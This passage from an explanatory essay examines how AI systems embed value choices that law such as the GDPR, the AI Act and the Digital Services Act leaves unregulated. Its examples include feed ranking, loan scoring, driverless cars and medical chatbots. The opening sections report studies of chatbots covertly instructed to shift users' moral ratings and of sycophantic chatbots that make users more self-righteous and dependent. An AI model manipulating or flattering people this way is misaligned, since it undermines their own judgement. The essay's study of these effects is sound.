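In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) tested shorter conversations with 53 people in Hong Kong. Participants rated how immoral certain acts were, such as a manager promoting an underperforming relative, on a scale from 1 to 9. A chatbot then followed secret instructions to argue for leniency if the first rating was high and for strictness if it was low. High ratings fell from an average of 7.5 to 7.0 after the conversation and 6.8 two weeks later. Low ratings, which only about half the participants gave, rose from 3.2 to 4.4 and then 4.7. Ratings barely changed for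 acts that people had discussed with a neutral chatbot.

A weakness of this design is that the chatbot always pushed towards the middle, and people who give an extreme rating once tend to give a more moderate one the next time even without a chatbot. The acts in the neutral condition started near the middle, so they are a poor check on this. Teng and colleagues report that further analyses ruled this explanation out. They also conclude that participants were unaware of the influence because participants found both chatbots equally likeable and convincing, but people can notice that a chatbot is pushing them and still like it.

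People may follow moral advice whether or not it comes with good arguments. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2025), in *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification*, found that users followed advice without reasons as readily as advice with them. The same was true when the researchers attributed the advice to a human moral adviser. They suspect that advice of any kind offers an easy way out of a dilemma. Their experiment used answers from an early version of ChatGPT, but Landes, Francis and Everett (2026), in *People defer to AI moral advice, but not blindly*, also found that good reasons persuaded people no more than giving no reasons. Absurd reasons may have made people less willing to follow the advice.

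A chatbot can also do harm by agreeing. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had 800 people discuss a real conflict from their own lives with either a flattering chatbot or a more critical one. Those with the flattering chatbot rated themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated its answers as better. If the daughter and her brother disagree about the ventilator and each consults a flattering chatbot, both may become more certain that they are right.

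The University of Kent's *People are wary of AI giving moral advice* reports four studies with 2,604 people, who trusted artificial moral advisers less than human ones, especially when the advice put the greatest overall good first. Distrust may do little to protect people from being swayed by AI. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026) showed people arguments by ChatGPT against their own answers to two dilemmas. More than 30% reversed their judgement in each, and general trust in AI did not predict who would. Wariness may also fade with use. In *Tailored to you* (2026), people who had spent a week asking chatbots for advice were more comfortable asking a chatbot than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert.

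None of these experiments involved a family at a hospital. A daughter who has known her father for 40 years may be much harder to sway than a volunteer reading about a runaway trolley. But she may also be exhausted and frightened, and want someone else to tell her what to do.

The company behind the chatbot largely determines which way its advice leans. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how it wants its models to behave. In October 2026 it reorganised the document around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published that month, makes faithfulness the foundation, within boundaries that OpenAI sets. At the hospital, the daughter is typing and her father is on the ventilator, so a chatbot that faithfully serves her intent may help her towards a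 choice he would have rejected. Outsiders can at least argue about the document because it is public, but no legislature voted on its values and no regulator has to approve them.

### A feed that millions scroll through

Suppose a social network changes how it ranks posts, and each of its 20 million users in one country becomes 0.1 percentage points less likely to vote. The effect on any one user is tiny, but about 20,000 fewer people vote, and none of those who stay home because of the change can tell that the feed was the reason.

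A post's position in a feed rarely affects anyone seriously enough for Article 22 of the GDPR to apply. The AI Act's list of high-risk systems includes those intended to influence elections or how people vote. A feed built to keep people scrolling has a different purpose, so the list doesn't cover it, even if it changes more votes than a campaign's own software.

The EU regulates feeds mainly through the Digital Services Act, a 2022 law on online services. Online platforms, other than small businesses, must explain in their terms which main factors determine what users see and why some factors count for more than others. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have further duties. They must:

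- offer a version of each feed that does not rely on profiling;
- assess every year the serious risks their services create, including risks to elections, public debate, children and mental health, and how their ranking contributes to them;
- take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" steps to reduce those risks; and
- pay for an independent audit and give approved researchers access to data.

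The European Commission can fine them up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover.

These duties come closer to the value choice than anything in the AI Act, because they concern a ranking's effect on everyone together. But the company writes the assessment, and the Digital Services Act has no scale for weighing one risk against another. A platform that counts a comment as five likes will spread more posts that start arguments, and fewer quiet ones, than a platform that counts it as two. Both could describe their measures as reasonable, the first by saying that it values debate and the second by saying that it values calm.

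The version without profiling does not remove the choice either. A chronological feed favours people who post often, and a feed ranked by popularity favours people who already have an audience. The Act also covers only services that spread what their users post. A newspaper that uses a program to arrange its own articles on its home page has none of these duties, however many people read it.

### The gap beside a cyclist

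When a driverless car chooses how much room to leave a cyclist, neither the AI Act's main duties nor Germany's ban on weighing people applies, but ordinary traffic rules do. Germany's traffic code requires at least 1.5 metres in towns and two metres elsewhere, and Britain's Highway Code also sets a minimum. In a German town, a car that always leaves 1.5 metres and one that leaves 1.8 metres where it can both comply, though they spread the risk differently. Only general standards, such as Britain's draft principle against a "disproportionate" increase in risk to any group, cover the extra 30 centimetres.

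Data protection law does little to help her, because the car doesn't have to identify her to choose a gap. The car's cameras may record her face, but its program needs only her position and speed.

### Two bakers and two loans

Under the European Commission's draft, a baker who trades in her own name is a "natural person", so a program built to check her personal finances for a loan is high-risk. A baker who guarantees a loan to her own company faces the same check and the same risk of losing her house, but the program that checks her finances is not classed as high-risk.

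Paragraph 74, which draws this distinction, is inconsistent. Under the sentence just before the one on guarantors, a program for scoring companies stays off the list only if its developer does not intend it to evaluate people's personal finances, which is what a check on a guarantor does. The result may also depend on what else the program is for. If the lender uses one program for both personal loans and guarantors, the program is high-risk because of the personal loans, and the second baker happens to benefit from the testing. She would not benefit if the lender bought a separate program for guarantors.

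Article 22 of the GDPR may still help her. Her score is personal data no matter who receives the loan, and a refusal could make her lose the business that provides her income. The lender would reply that its decision concerns the company. She has a better argument against an outside credit agency, because under the SCHUFA ruling a score can itself be a decision about the person scored. The Court of Justice has not had to decide whether the ruling covers someone who only guarantees a loan.

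The program's designers also had to decide how much an owner's old personal debts should count against a healthy business. Neither law would require them to justify their decision.

### Why the gaps keep recurring

An effect can be too small for any one person to complain about and still be large in total, as with the feed and the cyclist. Legislators have good reason to require a serious effect on one person, since otherwise every program that arranges supermarket shelves might need a review. The Digital Services Act avoids this problem by counting users instead. A legislature could similarly count cars and apply stricter duties once a manufacturer had, for example, 10,000 on the road.

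Data protection law does not apply to a program that uses no personal data. The wildfire program uses only data on wind and vegetation, but its output may determine which village gets a fire engine.

Advice is harder to regulate, and perhaps it should be, because a rule covering everything that influences a moral decision would also cover priests, newspaper columnists and friends. Even Colorado's broad test covers output that influences decisions on matters such as jobs and loans, not a daughter thinking through her own family's affairs. Treating chatbots separately might still be justified because a company can give the same leaning to millions of families at once, while a priest advises one family at a time and the next family may have a priest who disagrees.

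The gap for company loans would be the easiest to close, because the Commission could do it by deleting a sentence from its draft. Adding end-of-life advice to the AI Act's list would be harder, because the Commission would have to fit it into one of the eight existing areas and then explain how a developer should test advice that has no agreed right answer.

That difficulty affects even the program for emergency calls, the one case the AI Act clearly covers. Its developer has to measure how many emergencies each setting misses, but no outsider has to approve a design choice such as accepting three missed emergencies.

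### Does other law fill the gap?

One argument that these gaps matter little is that a decision may escape all the laws discussed so far and still be illegal. Negligence, discrimination, medical and consumer law apply to people and companies whatever software they use. These laws also need no definition of AI, so a hospital can't avoid them by calling its formula a regression. The liver score and the daughter's chatbot are good tests of this argument because the score causes a visible disadvantage, while the chatbot may leave no trace.

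In Britain, a young liver patient could rely on the Equality Act 2010. A public body that treats adults less favourably because of their age must show that this is a proportionate way to achieve a legitimate aim. NHS Blood and Transplant could cite the lives its scheme saves. The patient could answer that the five-year limit reflects which data was available, not a considered view about whom to save. A court would then have to examine the value choice itself, which is more than the AI Act's testing duties would achieve.

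The difficulty is getting to court. Sarah Meredith, the 31-year-old patient at the centre of the Financial Times investigation, learned of the score by accident. When she asked for explanations, the health service repeatedly told her that she would not understand. She also found no appeals process and no way for a doctor to override the score. A negligence claim would be harder still, because a patient would have to prove that a different formula would have given her a particular liver, and that careful designers would have used that formula.

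Pressure from patients, researchers and journalists seems to have achieved more so far than any lawsuit. A committee that reviewed the scheme in 2025 recommended a score based on need, an appeals process and an end to using age as an unadjusted factor, according to PSC Support's response, *NLOS*. PSC Support is a charity for people with a liver disease that often begins in their twenties or thirties. In its *Public NLOS Review Joint Patient Response* (2025), patient groups had also asked for independent experts to check the calculation. That December, Manas (2025) reported in *Medical Director Bulletin* that the review was complete and work would move on to putting it into practice. A patient group had first objected to the five-year limit ten years earlier.

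In the chatbot case, medical law provides a safeguard at the hospital. In England, if a patient cannot decide for himself and has not made his own legal arrangements, doctors must act in his best interests and consult his family where practicable, so a daughter who repeats a chatbot's bad advice does not decide her father's treatment. This protection is weaker where relatives have the final say, as in many American states.

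The company that made the chatbot is harder to hold liable. Medical device law applies to software that its maker intends for purposes such as diagnosis or treatment, and the maker of a general chatbot can disclaim those purposes. Consumer law would help if the company had advertised its chatbot as an impartial guide to such decisions. *Ethical and legal considerations in healthcare AI* raises the question of who is liable if an AI recommendation leads to care that the patient would not have wanted. A revised EU directive on defective products could make it easier to claim for a death or injury caused by software put on the market after 9 December 2026. The family would still have to show that the chatbot was defective and that the defect, rather than the stroke or the doctors' decision, caused the harm.

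They would struggle to show a defect from one conversation. The transcript may look kind, accurate and balanced even if the chatbot leans slightly towards continuing or ending treatment. Lyu and colleagues could detect such a lean because they measured people's views beforehand and compared two groups who had talked to different chatbots. The daughter has only the answers she received and no record of what she would have decided without them.
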